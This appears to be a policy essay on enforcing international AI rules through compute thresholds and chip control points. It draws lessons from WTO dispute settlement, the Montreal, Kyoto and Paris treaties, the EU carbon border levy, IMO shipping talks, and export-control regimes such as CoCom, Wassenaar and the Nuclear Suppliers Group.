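Better training methods reduce the compute a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, reports estimates ranging from a 3-fold to 60-fold reduction each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2-fold to 6-fold, citing a 2024 study. The 60-fold figure also appears in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett works. That estimate is based on the models that reached each ability level with the least compute so far, and it averages the trends using weights that its author calls subjective. It is probably best read as an upper bound.

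Even the lower estimates pose a problem for a fixed legal threshold. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, and a law covers every training run of at least that size. Two years later, a developer could produce the same ability in a run too small for the law to cover, using about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the compute needed falls 3-fold a year, or 2.8 × 10²² FLOP if it falls 60-fold a year.

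*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives some reason to think that small developers benefit less than these rates imply. It found that many of the measured gains depend on training at large scale. It estimates by extrapolation that two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023, measured logarithmically: the switch to the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and training data. If most gains do depend on large-scale training, someone with a small hidden cluster would still be at a considerable disadvantage.

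Matching a given AI capability gets cheaper over time, even as the most capable models continue to advance. Sastry and colleagues expect those models to keep coming from the few developers with the most compute, as long as more compute keeps improving models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated in November 2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows 5-fold a year. Access to compute may therefore remain a good guide to who can build the next frontier model, but stop being a reliable way to tell who can reproduce a dangerous older one.

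Developers could also split a training run across many small sites, each too small to require monitoring. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or lowering the size threshold for monitoring. Lowering the threshold would subject many more sites to inspection and make monitoring more intrusive overall.

Developers can improve a model's answers without further training by increasing inference, the computation it does when someone uses it. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that this lets a developer reach frontier abilities while staying under a training threshold. Inference is also harder to police than training, since a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train can run on a few, according to Barnett. Counting chips may miss part of the growth in inference. Epoch AI's *Publications* page reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while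 compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. However, Barnett also raises the possibility that a model becomes dangerous only with very large amounts of inference, in which case its user would still need a large cluster.

All this makes compute a less reliable measure of danger, so a fixed FLOP threshold in a statute will soon be out of date. Compute is weakened less as a source of leverage, because a company that wants to train the next frontier model still needs a great many chips, and a government that can withhold them can still impose a loss.

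### Six tests for a control point

This literature suggests a working list of six tests for any control point: coverage, visibility, fit, authority, staying power and reciprocity. Other authors might well divide the subject differently. The tests also do not add up to a score, because strong legal authority, for example, is of little use if nobody can see breaches.

Coverage depends on whether a party can bypass the control point. SWIFT had coverage because by 2000 nearly every major financial institution used it and no comparable service was available. Identity checks by a single cloud company lack coverage because, as Ansari notes, a customer whom one provider refuses can divide its work among others, including providers in other countries. The customer then loses very little from the refusal, so L is small however good the checks are.

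Visibility depends on whether others can detect a breach, and it can vary between rules at the same link. Breaches of a ban on building new frontier-scale data centres would usually be visible, since the buildings are large and need permits and a big power supply, although a determined state might hide one underground. Compliance with a promise to delete a dangerous model is not visible, as Barnett points out, because a developer could erase every copy and still have no way to prove it to a rival government. Many rules fall between these two. Officials can measure a data centre's electricity use from outside, but Ansari warns that they cannot use this alone to distinguish AI training from climate simulation or other heavy computing. Devices that meter computation on the chip itself might eventually help, but they need years of development.

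A control point fits well if the thing officials control tracks the danger they worry about. Nuclear material fits well because nobody can build a nuclear weapon without it. A general limit on training compute fits poorly if the worry is a specialised biology model, because, as Sastry and colleagues observe, models trained for narrow tasks on high-quality data can perform very well with far less compute than a general chatbot. A rule that fits poorly might deter every breach of its terms without reducing the danger.

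Authority requires legal power and a reason to use it. The United States and Europe had both when they acted together over SWIFT, but no American agency had the power to cut other countries off the internet. Those with the power may still lack a reason to use it, particularly if blocking a sale is expensive and the buyer's breach mainly endangers people elsewhere.

How long a control point lasts depends on how soon substitutes arrive. EUV lithography is likely to last because it took decades and billions of dollars to develop, and Barnett thinks a simpler way of making advanced chips is unlikely in the near term. The fixed training threshold becomes less effective every year as better algorithms substitute for compute. Barnett considers this algorithmic progress almost impossible to undo, but classes a refusal to accept international inspection as reversible, since a government can change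 its mind. If governments wait for proof of danger before they act, a control point may already have stopped working.

The last test, reciprocity, is whether the rule also constrains the state that holds the control point. Arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union met this test because each side limited its own weapons as well as the other's. American chip controls on China fail it because they do not limit American developers. A government under a one-sided rule can expect its rival to pull ahead while it complies, so it has more to gain from cheating and a strong reason to invest in a way around the control point. One-sided restraint by the stronger party is also fragile. In Gan's model of the pause, a leader that stops alone with a six-month lead loses that lead within a year.

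## What trade and climate agreements show about enforcement

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) limit their own tariffs in return for limits on everyone else's, so trade law meets the test of reciprocity that American chip controls fail. When a member breaches the rules, the injured country imposes the penalty itself, by raising barriers against the offender's exports. The WTO cannot fine a government or seize its goods, but it has a written procedure that determines when the injured country may raise barriers and by how much.

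### How a country wins the right to retaliate

1. The complaining country asks the other for consultations. If they have not settled the matter after 60 days, it may request a panel, usually of three trade experts.
2. The Dispute Settlement Body, in which every WTO member has a seat, sets up the panel. The accused country can block the first request. It cannot block the second, because only a consensus against the panel would stop it, and the complainant would have to join that consensus.
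3. The panel hears both sides and writes a report. The members adopt it under the same reversed rule, unless one side appeals.
4. On appeal, three of the seven members of the Appellate Body review the panel's legal reasoning, and the dispute body adopts the result.
5. The loser gets a reasonable period to comply, normally no more than 15 months.
6. If it does not comply and the two sides cannot agree on compensation, the winner may ask to suspend trade concessions, which usually means raising tariffs. The amount must match the harm to its trade, and arbitrators decide if the two sides dispute the figure.

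On 24 November 2026, the United States used the one block it is allowed against Brazil's request for a dispute panel on additional US duties, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

Retaliation can work well when the country that wins a dispute buys a lot from the country that loses. Canada and Mexico challenged an American law that made shops label meat with the countries where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered. In December 2015 arbitrators set their permitted retaliation at about $1 billion a year, and Congress repealed the rule for beef and pork within two weeks. Antigua and Barbuda also won a case against American restrictions on foreign online gambling. Because tariffs on its few American imports would mainly have hurt Antiguans, arbitrators let it suspend protection for American intellectual property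 instead, up to $21 million a year, but the United States kept its restrictions.

Even a large economy that wins a dispute gets limited help. Retaliation covers only harm that continues after the deadline for compliance, so a government can break a rule for several years while the case proceeds, comply by the deadline, and face no retaliation. In the inequality p × L > G, L is zero for a government that does this. Some governments that lose still don't comply. The United States lost a copyright case to the EU in 2000 and still reports on its progress toward compliance. *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), lists the 247th addendum to those reports.

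### Appeals that nobody can hear

The Appellate Body lost its quorum on 11 December 2019, when the terms of two of its last three members ended. WTO members appoint replacements by ordinary consensus, and the United States had been refusing its consent. It argues that the judges invented obligations the members never accepted. The WTO reports that 132 members proposed filling the vacancies for the 102nd time at the November 2026 meeting, and the United States again refused.

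The vacancies let a country that loses a case block the ruling by appealing it. Members cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending, and an appeal to the empty Appellate Body stays pending indefinitely. Without adoption, the loser has no deadline to comply and the winner has no permission to retaliate. Trade lawyers call this appealing into the void. At a meeting in February 2026, the United States did this after China won a ruling against American clean-energy tax credits (Kanth 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). It also blocked new appointments for the 95th time at that meeting.

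Indonesia and the EU have done the same. Indonesia appealed a ruling the EU had won on Indonesian raw-material exports. In its statements to the February 2026 meeting, published by the EEAS, the EU complained that this appeal blocked a final result. Yet according to Kanth, the EU had itself appealed a ruling on Indonesian stainless steel a few months before that meeting, after Indonesia refused to use a substitute court.

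That substitute is the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, whose participants agree to send appeals to arbitrators. The EU and China belong, but the United States does not. The EU also passed a law in 2021 that lets it retaliate without WTO approval if an opponent blocks a ruling by appealing to the defunct Appellate Body. Governments still find the WTO's dispute system worth using. MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026) counts 13 new disputes in 2025, up from 10 the year before.

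The fault lies in the appointment rule. The negotiators who wrote the procedure in the 1990s made it nearly impossible for a loser to block a panel, a ruling or retaliation, but they left appointments to ordinary consensus, so a single dissatisfied member could disable the rest of the procedure by blocking them. Anyone drafting an AI agreement with an inspectorate or a tribunal would also have to decide who appoints its staff and what happens when the parties disagree.

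### The security exception and China's chip complaint

The WTO's main treaty on trade in goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), generally forbids members to ban exports to one another. Article XXI makes an exception for action a member takes "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must relate to nuclear materials or to arms or supplies for a military, or be taken during a "war or other emergency in international relations". The United States reads the words "it considers" as covering the whole article, which would let each government alone decide whether the exception applies to its actions.

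Panels have rejected that reading. In 2019, in a case Ukraine brought over Russian limits on goods in transit, a panel held that panels could decide whether an emergency existed. It left the choice of security interests largely to the member, but required good faith and a plausible link between the interest and the measure. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine plainly qualified as an emergency. In December 2022, other panels ruled against the United States over its steel and aluminium tariffs and over origin labels on goods from Hong Kong, finding in each case that the tensions Washington described did not amount to an emergency. The United States appealed the rulings to an appeals body that could no longer hear cases.

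China filed its complaint about American chip controls on 12 December 2022, three days after the steel rulings. The National Law Review's *Chips Chatter* reports that the Biden administration called the WTO the wrong place to discuss national security, and notes that Washington could block any ruling against it by appealing. Taipei Times (2023) reported that the United States let Taiwan join the consultations but refused Russia. The WTO listed the case as still in consultations at the end of 2022, and there is no public sign that China has requested a panel since. When Washington extended its controls in November 2026 to computing power that foreign data centres sell to Chinese companies, Beijing promised "necessary measures", according to CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* (2026).

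No panel has decided whether chip controls fit the GATT's security exception, Article XXI. The United States could say that advanced chips supply China's military, but the controls also cover ordinary commercial buyers, and the argument is weaker for them. A licence condition about AI safety might have a firmer basis in Article XX, which permits measures needed to protect human life or health if a government applies them without arbitrary discrimination. A government that held its own developers to the same condition would pass that test much more easily. For now the legal merits matter little, because a country that loses can block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

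### Montreal, Kyoto and Paris

Three environmental treaties allow a rough comparison between ways of enforcing a promise.

| | Montreal Protocol (1987) | Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Paris Agreement (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Gases that destroy the ozone layer | Greenhouse gases from richer countries | Greenhouse gases from all parties |
| Participation | Every country | Most countries, but only richer ones had limits; the United States never ratified and Canada left | Nearly every country; the United States has left twice |
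| Cost of staying out or failing | Loss of trade in the gases and in products containing them | Deeper cuts in the next period | None beyond criticism |
| Result | Use of the gases down by about 98% from 1990 | World carbon dioxide emissions up by about half from 1990 to 2012 | World greenhouse gas emissions still at a record in 2024 |

The Montreal Protocol covers chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, and similar gases. Its parties stopped buying these gases from countries outside the treaty, later stopped selling to those countries, and banned imports from them of listed products containing the gases. As more countries joined, those outside had fewer countries left to trade these goods with. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the threat of these bans made membership self-enforcing, because every country preferred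 to be in the treaty once enough others were.

Poorer countries got ten more years to meet the first targets, along with money for the change from a fund that has now granted over $4 billion in total. The industry was also small. The American firm DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and it was already developing substitutes.

When a party failed to comply, the others combined trade restrictions with money. After Russia said in 1995 that it could not stop production on time, the other parties restricted its exports of the gases and international donors paid to close its plants. Production ended in 2000. Scientists who sample the atmosphere, rather than inspectors, discovered a later breach. They reported in 2018 that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against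 illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply.

Barrett may give enforcement too much credit. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) cites American government estimates from the 1980s that, even if the United States acted alone, cutting CFCs would cost it $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancers. A country with that much to gain hardly needs the threat of trade bans to make it act. The bans probably mattered more for countries with less at stake, such as those that hoped to attract CFC factories from the treaty's members.

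Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that missed its emissions target for 2008 to 2012 had to make up the excess in the following period, plus a 30% penalty. But countries negotiated their own targets for that following period, and any of them could leave with a year's notice. Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below the 1990 level. By 2009 its emissions were 17% above that level, and the environment minister said that buying enough credits to comply would cost about $14 billion. Canada gave notice in December 2011, and its withdrawal took effect 16 days before the 2008 to 2012 period ended.

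Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen (2016) found that all 36 countries that took part fully in the Kyoto Protocol's first period met their targets, and only nine needed to buy credits to do it. Much of the cut in emissions, however, came from the collapse of Soviet-era industry before anyone signed. The limits also did not apply to China or India, where emissions were growing fastest. In the second period, the countries with targets produced less than 15% of the world's emissions.

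Negotiators left penalties out of the Paris Agreement so that every country would join. Each party chooses its own target, reports on its progress and submits a new target every five years, and the treaty describes its compliance committee as "non-punitive". Only 13 of 195 parties met the February 2025 deadline for new targets. The UN Environment Programme estimated in late 2025 that the planet would warm by 2.8°C this century under current policies, compared with 3 to 3.5°C when the agreement was adopted. The agreement may have helped, since governments now plan around its targets and publish comparable data. But solar panels and batteries also became much cheaper over the decade, and nobody has clearly established how much each factor contributed.

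### Nordhaus's climate club

Countries that cut emissions pay the whole cost and share the benefit with everyone, including those that do nothing. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed to remedy this with a club whose members agree on a minimum price for carbon dioxide and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He preferred this to a tariff on the carbon in each product because it is simpler to run and puts more pressure on non-members, most of whose emissions do not come from making exports.

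A country outside the club has a reason to join when

t × X > C

Here t is the tariff, X is the value of the country's exports to the club, and C is the country's net cost of charging the club's carbon price. This simplifies Nordhaus's model by ignoring the part of the tariff that buyers in the club pay. If a country exports $200 billion of goods to the club, a 3% tariff costs it up to $6 billion a year. If complying with a carbon price of $25 a tonne costs $2 billion, the country joins.

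In Nordhaus's model of 15 regions, trade penalties could sustain a moderate climate rule but not a strict one. He tested carbon prices of $12.50, $25, $50 and $100 a tonne with tariffs from zero to 10%. With no tariff, he found no stable club that did more than minimal abatement. At $25, a tariff of a few per cent brought in nearly every region, but at $100, even a 10% tariff left much of the world outside. If the cost of cutting each further tonne rises at a steady rate, quadrupling the carbon price makes compliance about 16 times as expensive. In the example above, that raises the cost from $2 billion to $32 billion, while a 10% tariff costs only $20 billion, so it is cheaper to stay out and pay the tariff.

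Critics have focused on the model's omission of retaliation. Achim Hagen and Jan Schneider (2021) found that the threat of retaliatory tariffs helps a club that is already large but can weaken a small one. A uniform tariff on countries outside the club would also break the WTO rule against discriminating between WTO members, as Nordhaus acknowledged when he called for changes to trade law. Poorer countries object that they would pay for a problem that richer ones largely caused. *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Farid Farrokhi and Ahmad Lashkaripour, 2025), however, uses a trade model to predict large emissions cuts from a club that punishes non-members with tariffs, and very small cuts from carbon border taxes alone. The size of the club's cuts depends on which countries found it.

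No one has tried Nordhaus's version. The G7 launched a Climate Club in December 2022, but it has no common carbon price and no tariff.

### The EU carbon border levy

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) is closer to the border tax that Farrokhi and Lashkaripour found weak. European factories must hold a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and CBAM puts a matching charge on imports so that buyers don't switch to foreign goods made without permits. It has covered aluminium, cement, electricity, iron and steel, hydrogen and fertilisers since 1 January 2026 (Balkan Green Energy News, 2026).

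The charge on a tonne of goods, following the formula in EUROMETAL's *European Commission provides critical CBAM cost component*, is

(E − B × f) × P − D

E is the carbon dioxide released in making the goods. B is a benchmark for efficient European producers, and f is the share of that benchmark for which they still get free permits. Under current law, that share is 97.5% in 2026 and falls to zero by 2034. P is the certificate price, which follows the European permit price, and D is any carbon price the producer has paid at home. The European Commission's *Price of CBAM certificates* gives €75.36 for the first quarter of 2026. If making a tonne of steel emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the benchmark is assumed to be 1.4, and the producer has paid no carbon price at home, the charge is about €48. Without the free permits, it would be about €151.

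Importers will start buying certificates in February 2027 and must hand in those for 2026 by 30 September 2027. The penalty for a missing certificate is €100 a tonne, according to Mondaq, and the importer still has to supply the certificate. An importer that withholds one saves about €75 but loses about €175 if caught, so cheating loses money on average once the chance of detection passes 43%. Customs officers will have a starting point for detection because they already know what was imported and who imported it.

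The deduction for carbon prices paid abroad gives other governments a reason to charge their own, since they can then keep money that would otherwise go to the EU. The EU's rules on deductions explicitly include Turkey's new emissions trading scheme (Haas 2026, *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*). Turkey is the second-largest supplier of the covered goods by weight (Oral 2026, *AB karbon faturasını artırdı*), so the levy probably influenced its decision to create the scheme, though a carbon market also serves Turkey's climate targets. Britain plans a similar levy for 2027, which Silva (2026, *UK unveils indicative CBAM calculation values for 2027*) expects to cost importers considerably less than the EU's.

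The levy applies only to what a producer sells to the EU. A steelmaker with one clean plant and three dirty ones can send the clean plant's steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, fully satisfying the EU without cutting any emissions.

Russia has challenged the levy at the WTO. The EU refused consultations, citing the war in Ukraine, and the EEAS record shows that it opposed Russia's first request for a panel in July 2026. It also said it had "effectively suspended" its WTO obligations towards Russia to protect its essential security. *Panel to review EU carbon border adjustment mechanism and emissions trading scheme* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that Russia's second request succeeded on 25 September. Russia has not joined the substitute appeal arrangement, so whichever side loses could block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which cannot currently hear cases. The EU can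 collect the levy in the meantime.

### The shipping deal at the International Maritime Organization

Shipping produces about 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and most of it happens outside any country's territory. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, drafted a global rule, the Net-Zero Framework, to cut these emissions. Between 2028 and 2035, ships would have had to reduce their emissions per unit of fuel energy to meet a basic target and a stricter one. Ships that missed a target would have bought "remedial units" at $100 or $380 a tonne, depending on the target, and the money would have gone to a fund for cleaner shipping. The framework was an amendment to MARPOL, the pollution treaty that port inspectors already enforce, so it would have had a working enforcement system from the start.

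Inspectors have never enforced the IMO's draft shipping emissions rules because members have not adopted them. Members approved the draft in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16. Before the formal vote that October, the United States threatened supporting governments with port fees, visa restrictions and other penalties, and members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. At the meeting that ended on 4 December 2026, they did not vote on it. Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, reports that the IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, feared that forcing a decision would make the later work on guidelines and verification harder.

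Negotiators will instead work from a new outline. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains that the outline replaces the two targets with one, to be split at an unspecified later date. Companies that miss the target could invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into the fund. Those investments could earn a return, so a company might profit from missing its target. Ships would not have to comply before 2030.

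Most governments still supported the framework's core design, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). They included the EU and China, whose ports few large shipping companies could avoid. Those governments did not need the IMO to charge ships that call at their ports, and the EU has required permits for shipping emissions since 2024. But they wanted a single global rule, which opponents could obstruct. The American threats also worked much like Nordhaus's tariff in reverse, because they came from a large market and penalised countries for joining.

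### What an inspector can measure

These cases may be a poor guide to AI because they concern goods and gases. A customs officer can test whether a cylinder contains a CFC, but no test on an AI chip will show whether its future owner evaluates models properly.

The Montreal Protocol faced a similar problem. Its parties considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvent. In 1993 they decided that a ban was not feasible because inspectors had no practical way to tell these circuit boards from others. The most successful of the three treaties therefore enforced its trade rules only where inspectors could find evidence in the product itself.

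Other regimes regulate how goods are made even when the goods themselves show no trace of it. Steel from a high-emission plant looks the same at the port as steel from a low-emission one, so the EU relies on emissions measurements taken at the plant and checked by accredited verifiers. An importer without verified figures must use default values, which the Commission sets with a mark-up, so a low-emission producer saves money by letting the verifiers in. In the 1990s the United States banned shrimp imports from countries that did not require their boats to use devices that let sea turtles escape from the nets. The WTO's Appellate Body faulted the first version of the ban for treating countries unequally, and in 2001 accepted a revised version that allowed different but comparably effective methods. American officials enforced the ban by examining other countries' fishing programmes.

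AI rules could borrow these methods, but AI lacks several things that make carbon accounting possible. A tonne of carbon dioxide is the same everywhere, and a verifier can check a plant's claims against the fuel it bought and the steel it made. The quality of a safety test has no comparable unit. Officials can estimate the FLOP used in a training run, but this indicates the run's size, not how careful the developer was. There is also no AI equivalent of the atmosphere, where measurements exposed the CFC-11 producers without any factory inspections.

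Some AI rules come closer to the physical cases. Officials can count chips as they cross a border, and could count them again in a declared data centre. A commitment to limit hardware is therefore easier to enforce through trade than a commitment to test models for dangerous abilities. Checking that tests are done requires people or instruments where the work happens, and trade measures can only penalise refusal to admit them.

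### Which lessons carry over

The Montreal Protocol's trade bans applied to countries that stayed out as well as members that broke the rules, whereas the Kyoto Protocol's penalty applied only to members, and Canada avoided it by withdrawing. An AI agreement that punished signatories but left outsiders free to buy the same chips would have the same flaw as Kyoto. The supply of advanced chips is concentrated enough to make Montreal's approach conceivable. However, a country shut out of the CFC trade could buy substitutes and had little strategic reason to build its own industry, and neither condition holds well for chips.

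The Montreal Protocol's treatment of poorer countries also seems worth copying. States now spending heavily on their own data centres would have more reason to accept inspection if membership brought them computing power or technical help.

AI regulators could copy the carbon levy's unfavourable default by treating a data centre that refuses verification as if it were running the most dangerous workload its hardware allows. They could also copy the levy's exemption for small importers. Since a reform in 2025, companies that import less than 50 tonnes of most covered goods a year owe nothing, which exempts about 90% of importers while still covering about 99% of the emissions. A similar threshold for computing power would have to fall as algorithms improve.

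Letting companies pay instead of complying can work for climate targets, but not for AI safety rules. A shipping company that misses its emissions target can fund an equal cut elsewhere, leaving the climate no worse off. If a developer skips the evaluation of a dangerous model, another developer's careful work does not make that model safe. Fines could still deter violations, but only if they are so large that a developer would never choose to pay them rather than comply.

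The WTO's process is also too slow for AI. Years of consultations, panels and grace periods are tolerable when the harm is lost sales, which later tariffs can roughly offset. A frontier developer could finish a prohibited training run before a panel held its first hearing, so the penalty would have to start early, for instance with an automatic halt to chip deliveries during the investigation. That would give whoever controls the deliveries considerable power over everyone else, and governments would want some protection against false accusations before agreeing to it.

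National security is the hardest difference to overcome. The United States, the EU and Russia have all invoked it to set aside trade obligations, mostly over ordinary goods such as steel. Governments would have a better excuse for setting aside rules on frontier AI, because they regard it as a military technology as well as a commercial one.

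## What export-control regimes show about enforcement

Governments cite national security to escape trade rules, but they have also cooperated to protect it. Since 1949, groups of states have agreed on lists of militarily useful goods to withhold from other countries. The Cold War embargo and the looser arrangement that replaced it gave the targeted countries no standard way to qualify for the goods. Nuclear exporters offered one by agreeing to supply countries that accepted inspection.

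### CoCom and the allied embargo

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) coordinated Western restrictions on trade with the Soviet bloc and China from 1949 to 1994. By the end, its 17 members were every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. It had no founding treaty. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, describes it as a "gentlemen's agreement" with secret lists, about a dozen staff in Paris and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year.

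CoCom kept separate lists of munitions, nuclear items and "dual-use" goods, meaning civilian goods with military uses. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to a target country generally had to ask the others for an exception, and any of them could refuse. *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* (Grimmett, 2006) notes that the United States was the member most likely to refuse. Each government then carried out the decision through its own licensing and customs laws.

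CoCom had no penalty for a member that ignored it. Wrubel recounts that in 1976 the American company Cyril Bath asked to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government refused, then changed its mind because similar presses were available from France. French companies had exported them without asking CoCom. CoCom still turned down Cyril Bath because France had never admitted to the sales, and the company lost the order even though it had followed the procedure.

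The group lasted 45 years anyway, largely because of American pressure and a common adversary. The Battle Act of 1951 denied American aid to any country that let strategic goods go to the bloc, and most members relied on American troops for their defence. Members also gave up fairly little trade by complying. Marks (2023), in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, argues that the controls succeeded, but that they were helped a great deal by the Soviet Union and China having chosen to trade little with the West. In the early 1980s, trade with the East made up 2% to 6% of the larger European countries' total trade. China today trades far more with the countries that restrict its access to chips.

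### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

CoCom's best-known failure began when John Walker, an American naval officer in a spy ring, sold the Soviet Union secrets revealing that the US Navy was tracking Soviet submarines by the noise of their propellers. Soviet buyers then sought machines that could cut quieter propellers. In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, agreed to supply four computer-controlled milling machines, and Norway's Kongsberg supplied the computers to guide them. King's College London's *the toshiba kongsberg case* puts the price at $17.4 million.

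The machines could cut along nine axes at once, and CoCom's rules did not allow their export to the Soviet Union. The companies told licensing officials that the machines were a simpler two-axis model for a civilian plant in Leningrad. Japan's inspectors did not question the application or notice that Toshiba Machine had shipped something else.

Western intelligence agencies apparently missed the sale until 1985. According to Japanese officials, a manager at the trading firm that had arranged it demanded money for his silence and wrote to CoCom when nobody paid. Pentagon officials said they had pieced the story together from clues. In neither account did CoCom's own checks, which relied on certificates from the buyer's side, help uncover the sale. One Pentagon official estimated that the machines saved the Soviet Union seven to ten years of propeller development and would cost the United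 States $25 billion to $30 billion to counteract. Japan disputed the damage, and Soviet engineers had also made submarines quieter on their own.

The penalties came after newspapers reported the story in 1987. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year, raised the maximum prison term for such offences from three years to five, and promised to double its licensing staff. In 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years and barred their parent companies from most US government contracts.

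Some members of Congress had wanted to ban all Toshiba products. At the lower of the two estimates Wrubel cites, Toshiba sold $2.3 billion of goods a year in the United States, so a two-year ban would have cost it $4.6 billion in sales, more than 260 times the price of the milling machines. A penalty that large would deter a company even if the chance of detection were below 1%. But nobody at Toshiba Machine in 1981 had reason to expect one, so L in the inequality p × L > G was probably close to zero when the company made its decision. The threat of an import ban would also have done little to deter Kongsberg, which sold almost nothing in the United States. American companies that bought Toshiba's parts lobbied hard against the wider ban.

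### Wassenaar and the informal list

CoCom's members dissolved the group on 31 March 1994 because they no longer had a common adversary after the Soviet Union's collapse. The Wassenaar Arrangement began work in 1996 with Russia as a member. It covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, including electronics and computers. Its 42 members set the control lists by consensus, but each decides for itself whether to license a sale, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us*.

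Any CoCom member could block another's sale, whereas Wassenaar members can block new entries on the control list but not each other's sales. Grimmett explains that a member may sell an item that another has refused to sell to the same buyer, which officials call undercutting. It only has to notify the others, normally within 60 days. If Germany refuses to sell a laser and Italy then approves the sale, the buyer gets the laser, a German company loses the order, and Italy has broken no rule. This gives every member a reason not to be the first to refuse. The United States proposed a ban on undercutting in 1999, but Russian and Ukrainian delegates reportedly blocked it.

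The members never agreed on whom the controls should target. The United States wanted to name Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, while most of the others preferred a general aim of promoting stability. China has never joined. American officials said in the 1990s that its arms exports to Iran and Pakistan were among the reasons it had not been invited.

Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its vetoes have kept most strategically important technologies off the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list. EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* names quantum technology, advanced chipmaking tools and 3D printing among them. Members still agree on less contentious items. The Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports updated entries for lasers, cameras and parachutes, and the removal of some underwater lights.

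Like-minded governments have responded by adopting the blocked controls themselves. In September 2024 the United States introduced controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment, and waived the licence requirement for many exports to countries with equivalent rules. The EU followed in 2025, and Britain's matching rules took effect that December. Holland High Tech, a Dutch industry organisation, cites a Financial Times report that the EU's move was the first time since the invasion that the European Commission had acted without international consensus. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, describes a growing number of states doing the same. American and allied officials have also discussed a "Wassenaar minus one" that would leave Russia out, according to WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control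 regime* (2024).

Parallel national controls avoid the Russian veto, and they can work if the participating states make everything the buyer needs. But each government still grants its own licences, so one can undercut another. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites Wassenaar alongside the nuclear regime as a model for restricting large AI training runs. Wassenaar is a reasonable model for writing a common technical list, but it has no inspectors and no standard a buyer could meet to be sure of a licence.

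### The Nuclear Suppliers Group and supply for safeguards

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main nuclear exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Their first guidelines, published in 1978, required buyers to put imported nuclear items under inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). But a country could still open its imported reactor to inspectors and make plutonium for weapons in one it had built itself. The EU's carbon levy has a similar gap, because a steelmaker can satisfy it by exporting only from its cleanest plant.

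The United States tried to close the gap alone. A 1978 law made American nuclear exports conditional on "full-scope safeguards", meaning IAEA inspection of all of a country's peaceful nuclear activities. India refused, so the United States stopped supplying fuel to the Tarapur power station. France took over the supply a few years later, and India kept its other facilities closed to inspectors.

In 1992, after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme, the whole group adopted the full-scope condition. A country outside the five recognised nuclear powers must declare all its nuclear material to the IAEA before it can buy a reactor or its fuel. Inspectors then check the accounts with measurements, seals and cameras. The buyer's government also promises to use the goods peacefully and not to pass them on without consent. If the IAEA finds a serious breach, the suppliers can stop deliveries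 of fuel and parts.

This condition turns the power to deny into a means of enforcing a safety commitment. Under CoCom, a Soviet factory could not have obtained a milling machine by admitting inspectors. A country that wants a reactor, by contrast, knows what it has to accept, and an outside agency checks whether it complies. Because the country continues to need fuel, it still has something to lose after the reactor is running. South Korea shows how strong this incentive can be. In the early 1970s, it was exploring nuclear weapons while seeking a Canadian reactor and foreign loans. Canada insisted that it first join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires full-scope safeguards, and South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975. American security guarantees also influenced that decision.

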